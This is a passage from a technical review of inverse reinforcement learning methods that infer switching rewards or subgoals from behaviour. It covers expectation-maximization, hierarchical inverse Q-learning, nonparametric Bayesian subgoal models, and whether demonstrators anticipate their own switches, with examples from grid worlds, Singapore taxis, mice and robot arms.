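Nguyen and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated demonstrators with known rewards in two 5×5 grid worlds, where an action has its intended effect with probability 0.85. They compared it with clustering whole trajectories, which they implemented by fixing every probability of staying in a mode at 1 in their own algorithm. Both methods used K = 2.

In the first world, the demonstrator crosses land and water to reach a destination. One mode gives 20 points for land and the other gives 20 for water, and both give 30 for the destination. The demonstrator can change mode at only two states, where it switches from preferring water to preferring land with probability 0.5 and from land to water with probability 0.7. The algorithm learned a separate transition probability for each visited state. Its likelihood approached that of the true demonstrator as the number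 of trajectories grew, and clustering did clearly worse.

Some of the estimated switching probabilities were poor because few trajectories reached the relevant state in the relevant mode. Nguyen and colleagues found that these errors barely lowered the likelihood, for the same reason. A good likelihood is therefore weak evidence that any particular estimated switching probability is accurate.

In the second world, which has barriers, they removed every trajectory that passed through a certain barrier state before fitting the logit form. The estimated switching probabilities at that state were still very close to the true ones. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but the test was easy because the only switching feature that varies is whether a state has a barrier, so the held-out state had the same features as the barriers in the training data.

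One reviewer pointed out that these worlds have two or three reward features, which may be too few for clustering to work. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that in some cases a single reward with more features could explain the behaviour, but said they had designed the experiments for problems where no single reward can.

### Fifty-nine taxis in Singapore

The real data were GPS traces of 59 taxis that drove between the same two places on a network of 193 road segments. Each segment has seven reward features: six indicate which named road it belongs to, and the seventh is its distance from the destination. Switching depends on the taxi's speed and a constant. A reviewer asked why speed was not part of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues answered that drivers discover the speed of traffic on a road only once they are on it, so they can react to it but can't plan with it.

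The algorithm found two modes, direct and detour. In direct mode, the driver heads straight to the destination. Distance has a weight of −49, and Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route, has a weight of 35.7. In detour mode, the driver prefers a detour, with weights of 30.5 for Depot Road and 23.7 for Jalan Bukit Merah. Drivers almost never leave direct mode at any speed, but they tend to stay in detour mode while moving slowly and leave it once they speed up. The Viterbi algorithm assigned one taxi to detour mode on an uphill slip road off the expressway, and to direct mode from the next turn onwards. Clustering produced two rewards that both meant driving straight to the destination, and its likelihood was lower.

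Nguyen and colleagues averaged that log-likelihood over all the available trajectories, including those used for fitting, so the comparison was not held out. Most of the score came from new trajectories when they fitted the models to 10 taxis, but none of it did when they fitted them to all 59. On the training data, the switching model can score lower only if its search gets stuck, because it is more general. A reviewer noted that the algorithm maximises this same score, and suggested measuring how much reward the learned policies earn instead. Nguyen and colleagues replied that this requires the true rewards, which real data do not provide.

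The traces also come from different taxis, so the data can't rule out lasting differences between drivers. Nguyen and colleagues assume all the drivers share the same two rewards and switching rule. With one trip per taxi, a driver who always takes the detour road and then heads straight for the destination looks the same as one who changed plans that day. Several trips by the same drivers would help separate these two cases.

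Unlike the mouse's round trip, a sensible taxi route never uses a road segment twice, so a single reward for exactly the turns on that route could explain it. Switching does better than fixed types here because the seven features are too coarse to express a type such as "Depot Road first, then the shortest way". The result may well describe how these drivers think, but it depends on the features, as does the effect of speed. If drivers settle on a route at particular junctions, and traffic on the way to those junctions is slow, a model without any feature for the junctions will attribute the switch to speed.

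### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, by Hao Zhu and colleagues, keeps the alternation between posteriors and parameters but changes the transitions and the reward update. Its algorithm, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that the mode follows a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities in every state. The formulas for α, β and ξ are the same, except that τ_ij replaces τ_ij(s). The transition update becomes the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of steps in mode i that have a successor, as in the example at the fork. For K modes there are only K(K − 1) free transition probabilities, but the model cannot express that a mouse is more likely to stop being thirsty at the water port than anywhere else. It can still infer afterwards that the switch happened there, because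 the mouse's behaviour changes at that point.

The paper wrongly describes Nguyen and colleagues' method as limited to linearly solvable environments, a special class of decision problems that are easier to solve. Nguyen and colleagues solved ordinary decision problems and mentioned the special class only as a possible extension.

The larger change is in the reward update, which replaces gradient ascent with inverse action-value iteration. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, derived it for a single reward. They start from a soft-optimal policy with σ = 1, for which the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between two Q-values:

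Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

They value the next state with the ordinary maximum. Moving everything except the reward to one side gives

μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

and the equation above then says that r(s,a) − μ(s,a) is the same for every action in state s. So for any action a it equals the average over the other m − 1 actions:

r(s,a) − (1/(m−1)) Σ_{b≠a} r(s,b) = μ(s,a) − (1/(m−1)) Σ_{b≠a} μ(s,b)

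Written out for all m actions, this is a system of m linear equations in m unknown rewards. The matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(m−1) everywhere else. Each of its rows adds up to zero, so adding the same constant to all the rewards in a state changes nothing, and the system has infinitely many solutions. This is the one free value per state from Cao and colleagues' theorem. The smallest least-squares solution makes the rewards in each state average zero:

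r(s,a) = μ(s,a) − (1/m) Σ_b μ(s,b)

Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three corridors with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and nothing of value lies beyond any of them. The values of μ are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the inferred rewards are 1, 0 and −1. If the first corridor instead leads to a place with a discounted value of 1.5, its μ drops to −1.91 and the rewards become 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The demonstrator still prefers the first corridor, but the value of the place it leads to now explains that preference.

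To find μ in one state, the algorithm needs the Q-values of the states that follow it. If every path ends and no path loops, it can start from the final states and work backwards, visiting each state once. In a maze, it has to sweep through all the states repeatedly until the values settle, because a mouse can turn round. The "closed form" applies to each state only once its successors are known. The method is still much faster than solving a decision problem for every trial value of the reward. In a standard simulated benchmark, Kalweit and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over maximum-entropy methods.

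To combine this with EM, hierarchical inverse Q-learning builds a separate dataset for each mode, including each step with probability equal to its posterior for that mode. It estimates the mode's policy from the action frequencies in that dataset, then solves for the reward. The method loses EM's guarantee that the likelihood never decreases, because an unlucky random draw can lower it.

With a free reward for every state and action (508 per mode in the mouse maze, against seven weights per mode for the taxis), the rewards also no longer restrict the behaviour. The model can reproduce any policy that gives each action a positive probability. The best-fitting policy for a mode is then the weighted frequency of each action in each state, and the reward re-expresses those frequencies. A high held-out likelihood supports the claim that the demonstrator switches between policies, but the evidence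 that each policy pursues a goal has to come from whether the recovered rewards look like goals. Nguyen and colleagues' linear rewards are less flexible, but they rule out some behaviour and assign rewards to states that nobody visited.

### Learning without the transition probabilities

Inverse action-value iteration uses P(s′|s,a), which the analyst may not have. The model-free variant replaces it with running averages over observed steps. After seeing the demonstrator move from s to s′ by action a, it updates a "shifted" Q-value, which stands for the discounted future without the immediate reward:

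Q_sh(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q_sh(s,a) + η γ max_b Q(s′,b)

Here η is a learning rate. The algorithm estimates log π(a|s) from visit counts and subtracts Q_sh(s,a) to get μ(s,a). It then moves r(s,a) a little towards the value required by the linear system, and Q(s,a) a little towards r(s,a) + γ max_b Q(s′,b). Actions that the demonstrator never took keep their initial shifted values, so this variant needs data that cover most actions in most states.

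### A comparison with smoothly changing rewards

The paper on hierarchical inverse Q-learning mainly compares its method with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, by Zoe Ashwood and colleagues, which models the reward as a mixture of a few maps whose weights drift smoothly. The simulated demonstrator crosses a 5×5 grid from corner to corner. Each time it hits a barrier, it switches between going on and going home with probability 0.3. If it is still travelling at the eighth step, it gives up with probability 0.5.

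These switches depend on place and time, which contradicts the assumption that the Markov chain is the same everywhere. Even so, the algorithm's test likelihood came close to that of the true demonstrator as the number of trajectories grew, and the average probability of having given up followed the true curve. The smooth method did worse on both measures, even when its settings allowed fast drift.

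The results were mixed for recovering the policies themselves. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning had a state-value error of 5.58 for the mode that goes on and 6.39 for the mode that gives up. With the right smoothness setting, the rival method reached 2.97 for the mode that goes on but did poorly on the other. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning also predicted behaviour better when both methods had only one mode, so part of its advantage comes from how it solves for rewards rather than from switching.

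### Local optima, labels and the number of modes

EM can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood that isn't the highest, depending on where it starts. It can also stop at a point that isn't a maximum. If two modes start with identical rewards and transition probabilities, every step is equally likely under both, so they receive the same updates and never separate. The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starting points. Nguyen and colleagues told their reviewers that they used 15 starts per experiment, but the published paper gives 20. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning uses 10, each initialised with a probability of about 0.95 of staying in the same mode.

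The rule for choosing among runs also matters. Nguyen and colleagues chose the run with the highest expected log-likelihood F. For any given parameters, the log-likelihood equals F plus the entropy of the mode sequence, which measures how uncertain the segmentation is. Choosing by F therefore favours runs with sharply separated modes over runs that explain the actions better but leave the moments of switching uncertain. Choosing the run with the highest likelihood on the test data, as in the experiments with hierarchical inverse Q-learning, makes the reported test scores somewhat optimistic.

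Even a perfect search cannot determine which mode is "mode 1" and which is "mode 2", because swapping the labels everywhere changes no prediction. For K modes, the same solution therefore exists in K! versions. This is harmless within a single run, but averaging the rewards of mode 1 over several runs or animals may mix thirst with tiredness. To address this, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* fits one model to the pooled data of all the animals and starts each animal's own fit from the result. This tends to keep the labels aligned, but it also biases the search towards modes that the animals share.

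Choosing K is harder, because a larger K can always match the likelihood of a smaller one on the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tried three modes for the taxis, saw that two of the rewards were similar and reduced the number of modes to two. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning uses the Bayesian information criterion, p log N − 2 log L, where p is the number of parameters, N the number of observations and L the maximised likelihood. Lower values are better. In one experiment, two and three modes both looked reasonable on this criterion, and three was chosen for biological interpretability.

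Held-out likelihood is another way to choose the number of modes, but it may keep rising as modes are added. In the mouse maze, Sheng and colleagues found that the test log-likelihood per step rose from −0.87 with one mode to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. On recordings of robot arms under human control, it rose from −2.52 to −0.82 over the same range, with no sign of levelling off. They chose four modes for the robots because a fifth produced segments too short to name. Their model assigns modes with a network that reads the current action as well as the state, so extra modes can raise the likelihood without making the model better at predicting actions. Even without this problem, the likelihood could keep rising, because real behaviour is never exactly soft-optimal and extra modes can fit the discrepancy. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*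 (2026) infers the number of modes, but it allows only one mode per trajectory.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods keep the alternation but use more flexible switching rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets switches depend on the state and rewards depend on recent history. Sheng and colleagues replace the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network and keep inverse action-value iteration. Their E-step needs K operations per step instead of K², but this saves little time in practice. In the maze, the E-step took 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second iteration, and most of the iteration was spent on the rewards.

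Other methods segment the trajectory before learning from it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes THEMES, which divides records of students and hospital patients into temporally coherent segments and then learns policies for them. On one educational and three clinical datasets, it predicted decisions better than methods without such segments and other hierarchical methods.

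Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, revisit Ng and Russell's linear program. When a demonstrator alternates between conflicting subgoals, the original program tends to return a reward of zero everywhere, because no other reward makes all the behaviour optimal. Zhu et al. instead require optimality only within each segment of the behaviour, and only for the states visited there. The problem for each segment is convex, so any local optimum is also global and the reward step needs no restarts. However, the method needs the segment boundaries as input. In their example, a "greedy snake" chases a target that jumps to a random place on a 48×48 grid after each capture, and they supply the jump times.

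*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds, without EM, the sequence of rewards that explains a time-varying policy with the fewest switches. The algorithm starts at the end of the record and extends a segment backwards for as long as a single constant reward can explain it, which it checks by testing whether a system of linear equations has a solution. When the system has no solution, the algorithm starts a new segment. No other valid sequence of rewards can have segments that reach further back, so none has fewer switches. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, finds the exact optimum without restarts, and doesn't need K.

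It requires much more data, however, because its input is the probability of every action in every state at every moment, and a single trajectory shows only one action at each moment. Estimating these probabilities requires many trajectories that switch at the same times, as might happen if every driver reacted to a toll that starts at noon. The algorithm also returns a new reward for each segment without checking whether an earlier one has come back, so for a mouse that is thirsty five times in a night, it would return five separate rewards for thirst.

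## Finding subgoals without fixing their number in advance

Expectation-maximization requires the number of modes K in advance, and the analyst often has no good way to choose it. Bayesian nonparametric methods instead put a prior over all possible groupings of the steps, from one group for the whole record to a separate group for each step, and infer the number of groups along with the other unknowns. Later steps can join an existing group, so a single reward for thirst may be enough to explain the behaviour of a mouse that is thirsty five times in a night. Several of these methods also keep each group's reward simple by making it a subgoal, which rewards reaching one state.

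### The Chinese restaurant process

The usual prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process, which imagines a restaurant with unlimited tables. Customers enter one at a time and tend to join popular tables. If i − 1 customers are seated, n_j of them at table j, the next customer joins table j with probability n_j/(i − 1 + η) and starts a new table with probability η/(i − 1 + η). A larger concentration parameter η makes new tables more likely. For example, if η = 1 and six customers occupy two tables, four at one and two at the other, the seventh joins the larger table with probability 4/7, joins the smaller one with probability 2/7 and starts a new one with probability 1/7.

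Adding up the probabilities of starting a new table gives the expected number of tables:

| η | 100 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 69.6 |

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) used the Dirichlet process, which is closely related to the Chinese restaurant process, to group whole trajectories. Their model assigns each trajectory a single reward function but doesn't limit the number of reward functions. To find changes within a trajectory, a model has to group individual steps instead.

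### A subgoal for every step

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) assigns every step to a subgoal. A subgoal g gives a constant reward in state g and zero elsewhere. From this reward, the analyst computes the Q-values Q_g of a demonstrator that will pursue g forever. The action likelihood is the usual soft-optimal rule, π(a|s,g) ∝ exp(Q_g(s,a)/σ).

The unknowns are the group z_i of every step and the subgoal g_j of every group. There are far too many groupings to list, so Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others at their current values. The sampler starts with all the steps in one group and then makes repeated sweeps through the data. In each sweep it first redraws the subgoal of every group, choosing g for group j with probability proportional to

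P(g) Π_{i in group j} π(a_i|s_i,g)

where P(g) is the prior over subgoals. (The paper prints a sum over the steps, but the steps are independent given the subgoal, so their probabilities multiply.) The sampler then redraws the group of every step:

P(z_i = j | everything else) ∝ n_j π(a_i|s_i,g_j) for an existing group

P(z_i = new | everything else) ∝ η π(a_i|s_i,g_new) for a new group

Here n_j is the number of other steps in group j, and g_new is a fresh draw from the prior.

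Suppose ten of a mouse's other steps currently belong to the water port and five to the exit, and η = 1. The step being resampled goes towards the exit. A step in that direction has probability 0.1 if the mouse is after water, 0.9 if it is leaving and, say, 0.5 under the newly drawn subgoal. The three weights are 10 × 0.1 = 1, 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the sampler assigns the step to the port with probability 17%, to the exit with 75% and to the new subgoal with 8%. Over many sweeps, the share of samples in which a step belongs to a subgoal estimates the step's mode posterior for that subgoal.

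Michini and How restrict subgoals to states that the demonstrator visited, so their algorithm can solve the decision problem only once for each visited state, before sampling starts. Expectation-maximization with reward weights has to solve it at every gradient step.

Michini and How tested the method on a 20×20 grid where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn. The number of mispredicted actions reached its minimum after about 40 sweeps, and the sampler found all three locations. In a comparison on data from a single reward function, the method took 15.3 seconds to start and 0.21 seconds per sweep. Three single-reward algorithms started in about half a second but needed 1.16 to 3.27 seconds per iteration. After 20 iterations, when all but one of the methods had reached the same minimum, the subgoal method had taken about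 20 seconds in total, and the two faster single-reward algorithms about 24 and 33 seconds. Michini and How caution that they had not optimised any of the code.

In the last test, the demonstrator visited four subgoals in a loop and ended where it had started. The subgoal method recovered all four, while the single-reward algorithms never settled. Like the taxi routes, though, the path never crosses itself, so a single reward on states and actions could also explain it, which weakens the evidence for switching. The single-reward algorithms failed because their rewards depended only on features of the state. Michini and How also counted errors on the same steps they had used for fitting, so the tests measure how well the subgoals describe behaviour, not how well they predict it.

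### Why the model flips between subgoals

Under the restaurant process, the probability of a grouping doesn't depend on the order of the steps. With η = 1 and three steps, the groupings AAB, ABB and ABA each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so switching subgoals once is no more likely than switching and then switching back. Such assignments, called exchangeable, are equivalent to drawing a share for each subgoal once and then picking each step's subgoal independently according to those shares. This is the memoryless mixture from the fork example with an unlimited number of modes. A single unrestricted reward can always reproduce such a mixture's average policy, so the method finds several subgoals only because it requires each reward to be concentrated on one state.

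Ignoring order makes the method sensitive to noise. The 75% probability in the mouse example is the same whether the step comes during a run to the port or a run home. In the two-mode model with a 0.95 probability of staying in a mode, a single step towards the exit between two steps known to belong to water mode has only a 2.4% chance of belonging to home mode, because the mouse would have had to switch modes twice.

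The model also tends to create redundant subgoals. A mouse six forks from the port makes the same turn whether its subgoal is the port or the next fork on the way. The sampler can therefore divide one trip among several subgoals along the route and move steps between them with almost no loss of probability. In Michini and How's first test, the subgoal locations were correct after 100 sweeps, but the assignments of ambiguous steps had not settled.

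Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, point out that in a new state, the model gives each subgoal a probability based only on how many past steps belong to it. If 70% of the steps belonged to the port, the model gives about a 70% chance that a mouse anywhere in the maze is after water, even if it has just drunk. Michini and How proposed accounting for the new state by summing over the demonstrator's possible actions there, but this changes nothing because the action probabilities add up to 1 under every subgoal. They also suggested following the subgoals as waypoints in the observed order, but this needs a measure of distance between states and doesn't work for several trajectories that visit subgoals in different orders.

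### Sticky transitions

Surana and Srivastava (2014) restored time order by treating the groups as modes of a hidden Markov model, each with its own decision problem. They called this a switched Markov decision process. Their prior is the sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, which allows an unlimited number of modes. Each mode has its own list of transition probabilities, and these lists vary around one shared list of weights ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on. "Hierarchical" refers to these two levels. Without the shared list, each mode would lead to new modes of its own, and the mouse could never return to an earlier mode such as thirst.

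In the plain version, the expected probability of moving to mode j is ρ_j from every mode, including j itself, so the prior does not favour staying. The sticky version adds an extra weight κ to staying:

E[P(j|i)] = (η ρ_j + κ · 1[i = j]) / (η + κ)

where 1[i = j] equals 1 if the two modes are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose thirst has a shared weight of 0.2 and η = 1. With κ = 0, a thirsty mouse has an expected probability of 0.2 of being thirsty at the next step. With κ = 19, this rises to 0.96, and the expected probability of becoming thirsty from any other mode falls to 0.01. These are only prior expectations, and the data can move them.

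Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011) developed this prior in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* for recordings of meetings, where the task is to work out who spoke when without knowing how many people were present. The plain version split speakers into redundant modes and switched rapidly between them. Switching between two identical copies of a mode predicts the data as well as staying in one, so only the prior can discourage it, and the plain prior does so too weakly. Stickiness makes every switch less probable under the prior. *Probabilistic Trajectory Segmentation* (2018) describes the same fault in a model of movement demonstrations. That model switched constantly until it included κ.

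Stickiness makes long segments more likely, but their lengths still follow a geometric distribution, in which the chance of leaving a mode is the same at every step. Fox and colleagues found that this fitted the lengths of speakers' turns reasonably well. It fits a mouse's runs less well, because a mouse heading for the port from the entrance passes six forks and usually ends its run at the port. In the sticky model, the same two parameters control both how long modes last and how similar their transitions are. *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2020) instead gives each mode its own probability of staying, drawn from a beta distribution, so the analyst can set the two properties separately.

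Surana and Tannenbaum (2015), in *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*, tested the switched model on simulated people walking among buildings. Each person switched among three destinations. The reward in each mode was a weighted sum of four features, one for buildings to avoid and one for closeness to each destination. In a run of 5,000 sampling iterations, the method found three modes that matched the destinations. A Bayesian method with one reward never found weights that explained the data well, and its predictions of where a person would go next kept changing.

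This comparison shows that a single reward was inadequate, but not what the nonparametric prior adds, because the other model had only one mode. A switching model with K = 3 might have done equally well. The features also already included the locations of the three destinations, so the method only had to infer when each one mattered.

Ranchod and colleagues (2015) extended the approach to skill discovery, which looks for goal-directed pieces of behaviour that a learner can reuse in other tasks. In their method, nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation, all trajectories share a library of reward functions, but each trajectory uses only some of them. A beta process prior makes a new trajectory likely to use skills that many earlier ones used, but also allows new skills. If every trajectory comes from a different person, the set of skills a person uses can represent a lasting difference between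 people, while the order in which they appear represents switching. A short trajectory may miss some of a person's skills, so several trajectories per person are needed to distinguish lasting differences from switching.

### Subgoals tied to nearby states or times

Šošić and colleagues kept subgoals at single states but replaced the restaurant process with a distance-dependent version. Each customer picks another customer to sit with, or sits alone, and everyone connected through these links shares a table. The probability of linking to another customer is proportional to a function f that decreases with distance, so nearby customers usually share a table.

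They offer two models. In the spatial model, the customers are states, and the distance from one state to another is the expected number of steps the best policy takes to get there. Every state belongs to exactly one subgoal. This is close to a literal answer to the question about "locally consistent" rewards in the two founding papers, but it means the model cannot explain the mouse's faultless round trips. In the temporal model, the customers are steps and the distance is the time between them, so the same fork can be assigned to the port subgoal on the way in and the exit subgoal on the way out.

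If f falls to zero at long distances, the temporal model is unlikely to connect a mouse's thirst at midnight with its thirst at three in the morning. Šošić and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small constant to f, so that distant steps can still share a subgoal.

The sampler redraws one link at a time. If a link would join groups A and B, its weight is f times

L(A∪B) / (L(A) L(B)), where L(C) = Σ_g P(g) Π_{i in C} π(a_i|s_i,g)

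Suppose the only possible subgoals are the port and the exit, equally likely beforehand, and each group consists of three steps. If all six steps go towards the port, the ratio is 2.0, which favours the link. If one group heads for the port and the other for the exit, the ratio is 0.0055. A single new link can move a whole group, so the sampler explores groupings faster than one that moves one step at a time.

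Šošić and colleagues also changed the action likelihood. In the original rule, doubling the reward at the subgoal makes the demonstrator look more skilled, although the task is the same. The rule is also biased towards subgoals in corners and along walls, because a demonstrator there has few ways to leave and collects the reward often. Their version rescales the Q-values in every state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the effect of the reward's size and reduces the bias towards corners and walls. However, it also makes the best action more likely than the worst by the same factor in every state, even where the choice hardly matters.

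The spatial model can predict actions in states the demonstrator never visited by linking them to nearby states. Šošić and colleagues tested it on random decision problems with 100 states and 10 actions, using ten-step trajectories in which the demonstrator chose the best action 90% of the time. When few states carried rewards and data were limited, both the spatial model and Michini and How's method did better than single-reward methods. With more rewarded states, Michini and How's method deteriorated sharply, while the spatial model still outperformed all the others. Michini and How's method still did worse than the spatial model when, after inferring the subgoals, it gave each new state the subgoal of the nearest observed step. The demonstrator in these problems had one fixed reward, so the experiment supports subgoals as an efficient description of behaviour but does not test whether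 the method can detect switching.

Šošić and colleagues ran a more relevant test of the temporal model on a robot arm with seven joints. People guided the arm by hand through eight tasks, and the recordings were reduced to five positions per second on a grid of 1 cm squares. The researchers labelled the true subgoals by hand and measured how far each method's inferred subgoal was from the labelled one at every moment. The temporal model's median error was about the width of a grid square in most tasks, and on average more than 70% lower than that of Michini and How's method. Errors were largest around the switches between subgoals, where the hand labels were somewhat subjective.

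The compared methods differed in both the prior and the action likelihood, and Šošić and colleagues credit both differences for the improvement. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show how much time order contributed. The method also used the whole recording to infer each subgoal, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it could follow a demonstrator in real time.

### Finding the boundaries before the rewards

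In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) find the segments without a reward model. They slide a short window along each demonstration and group windows with similar local motion, using a mixture of Gaussians with no fixed number of components. They place a boundary wherever consecutive windows belong to different groups. They then group boundaries that occur at similar places and times in several demonstrations, and treat each resulting region as a subgoal.

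The algorithm then records which subgoals the demonstrator has already reached, in order, as a list of zeros and ones. It adds this list to the state and runs ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This gives a single reward that depends on progress through the task, so behaviour at the same place can change without a hidden mode.

From five demonstrations of parallel parking, the method found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. A learner trained on the resulting reward parked successfully 93% of the time after 1,250 practice runs, compared with 60% for one trained on a reward inferred without segments. When Krishnan and colleagues hid the car's speed from the learner, the success rate after 2,000 runs was 86% with segments and under 10% without them. In a maze with only one route to the goal, however, adding segments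 made learning 60% slower.

These scores measure how useful a reward is for training, not whether it matches what the demonstrator wanted. The method would put a boundary where a driver follows a bend in the road with the same goal as before, and would miss a change of goal on a straight road if the driver kept the same speed and direction. It also assumes that the subgoals come in a fixed order, whereas a mouse that has just drunk water sometimes explores and sometimes goes home. Šošić and colleagues add that each stage passes only its best guess to the next, so the reward stage cannot correct a misplaced boundary.

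### Sampling time, concentration and single-state rewards

The amount of computation that sampling requires depends heavily on the form of the reward. If each subgoal is a single state, the list of candidates is finite, so the algorithm can solve all the decision problems in advance. This is not possible when the reward is built from freely weighted features, as in Ranchod and colleagues' method. That method has to run several rounds of inverse reinforcement learning within each sampling step, which Šošić and colleagues identify as its main drawback.

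Even with single-state subgoals, long records require a lot of computation. The work in one sweep of the temporal model grows with the number of candidate subgoals, the number of groups and the square of the number of steps. A seven-hour record at the mouse's rate has about 14,000 steps. With 127 candidate locations and three groups, one sweep takes roughly 75 billion operations, while a forward pass with three modes takes about 126,000. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise identifies large state spaces and long trajectories as the weak point of Michini and How's approach. Michini and colleagues later used approximate planning and compared the demonstrator's actions with those of an existing controller, which avoids dividing space into a grid.

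With these methods, the analyst still partly chooses K, because η affects how many groups appear. In the table above, raising η from 0.1 to 10 raises the expected number of groups in 100 steps from 1.5 to 24. Strong evidence can override this, but η matters most for short or ambiguous segments, where the analyst most needs help. Fox and colleagues put a prior on κ as well, so that the data can inform the amount of stickiness. The assumed noise σ also affects the number of groups. If the analyst assumes a very reliable demonstrator, the model will treat mistakes as new subgoals, while assuming a careless one will make it treat real changes as mistakes. A posterior that favours four groups therefore depends on these settings, whether or not the data could ever reveal the true number.

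Restricting subgoals to visited states saves computation, but it excludes any goal the demonstrator gave up on before reaching. A taxi driver who sets off for the airport and turns back halfway would appear to have been heading for the place where the taxi turned. Šošić and colleagues' model can consider unvisited states, but this requires solving more decision problems.

Some motives also can't be represented by a single state, such as the preference for land or for water in Nguyen and colleagues' first simulated world. Michini and How partly address this by allowing a subgoal to cover all states with the same features, such as every land state. Exploration, which took up most of the mice's time in the maze, is harder to represent. A long enough chain of single-state subgoals could reproduce the mice's paths, but it would imply that they wanted to reach dozens of particular corridors rather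 than to look around.

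## Whether the demonstrator foresees its own switches

The methods described so far compute each mode's policy as if that mode would last forever. Econometric models usually assume anticipation, meaning that people know how likely their wants are to change and plan accordingly. The same behaviour can imply very different rewards depending on whether the analyst assumes anticipation.

### Two Bellman equations

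The equation that defines Q in terms of V is a Bellman equation. Without anticipation, every mode z has its own:

Q_z(s,a) = r_z(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_z(s′)

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* computes each mode's Q-values separately and estimates the mode transition probabilities in another step, so these probabilities have no effect on the demonstrator's plans. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* defines a decision process in which the mode can change at every step, but its algorithm also computes each mode's Q-values separately.

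With anticipation, a single equation covers all the modes:

Q(s,z,a) = r_z(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_z′ P(z′|z,s′) V(s′,z′)

The demonstrator now averages over the modes it might be in at the next step. This is a special case of the equation in Aguirregabiria and Mira's survey, where the agent averages over future values of two parts of the state, one that the analyst observes and one that only the agent observes. Aguirregabiria and Mira also assume that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, which for a hidden mode means that the mouse knows exactly how likely its thirst is to end.

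Assuming that the demonstrator doesn't anticipate its switches makes estimation easier. Expectation-maximization can update the rewards and the mode transitions separately only because the transitions don't affect the policies. If the demonstrator does anticipate its switches, changing one transition probability can alter the policy in every mode. Econometricians have developed estimators for this harder problem.

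Anticipation also requires the rewards of different modes to be on a common scale, because the equation adds their values. If the mouse doesn't foresee its switches, adding 10 to every reward in home mode changes no prediction, but if it does foresee them and switching depends on place, the addition gives it a reason to go wherever home mode is most likely to start.

### Switches that nobody can see coming

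Nguyen and colleagues give a different reason for leaving out anticipation, which extends their point that drivers learn the speed of traffic only on arrival. The features that drive switching may also change over time in unknown ways. An agent that does not know these features for every state, or at least their distribution, cannot calculate the switching probabilities in advance and so cannot plan with them. It therefore prepares a separate policy for each mode beforehand and switches between them as it goes.

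This is a good argument about a learner that has only just inferred the rewards and does not know the roads, but it is weaker for the demonstrator, who may have driven them for years. Planning requires only the average switching probability. Suppose a road is slow on 60% of mornings, and a driver changes plans there with probability 0.5 when it is slow and 0.1 when it is not. The driver can plan using the average, 0.34, without knowing this morning's traffic. The argument is also weaker in the version of the model with a fixed switching probability for each state, because the agent then has no features to wait for.

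Assuming that the demonstrator ignores future switches is reasonable when they come as a surprise, as with a toll that the driver did not know about. The assumption also does little harm when switches are rare. If a wish persists with probability 0.999 per step, the chance of losing it within five steps is about 0.5%. If a mouse's thirst ends only when it drinks, the mouse can plan its route to the water as though the thirst were permanent. The assumption is much less plausible for hunger, tiredness or the end of a working day, which people can anticipate.

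### When a short-lived wish looks like impatience

Suppose a demonstrator wants to reach a goal five steps away for a reward R. The discount factor is 0.95, and at each step the wish persists with probability 0.8. Once lost, the wish never returns, and nothing else has any value.

A demonstrator that does not foresee its own switches multiplies the goal's value by 0.95 at each step for the delay, so it values the goal at 0.95^5 R, or about 0.77R. A demonstrator that foresees them also multiplies by 0.8 at each step, the chance that it keeps the same wish, so it values the goal at 0.76^5 R, or about 0.25R.

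Suppose an observer sees that the demonstrator is equally likely to set off for the goal and to take an immediate reward of 1, so the two options must have the same value. If the demonstrator does not anticipate its switches, R is 1/0.774, or about 1.29. If it does, R is 1/0.254, or about 3.94. These estimates differ by a factor of 1/0.8^5, or 3.05, so an observer who wrongly assumes no anticipation will infer about a third of the true reward, and one who wrongly assumes anticipation will infer about three times as much as the true reward. The error grows with distance, from a factor of 1.25 for a goal one step away to 9.3 for a goal ten steps away.

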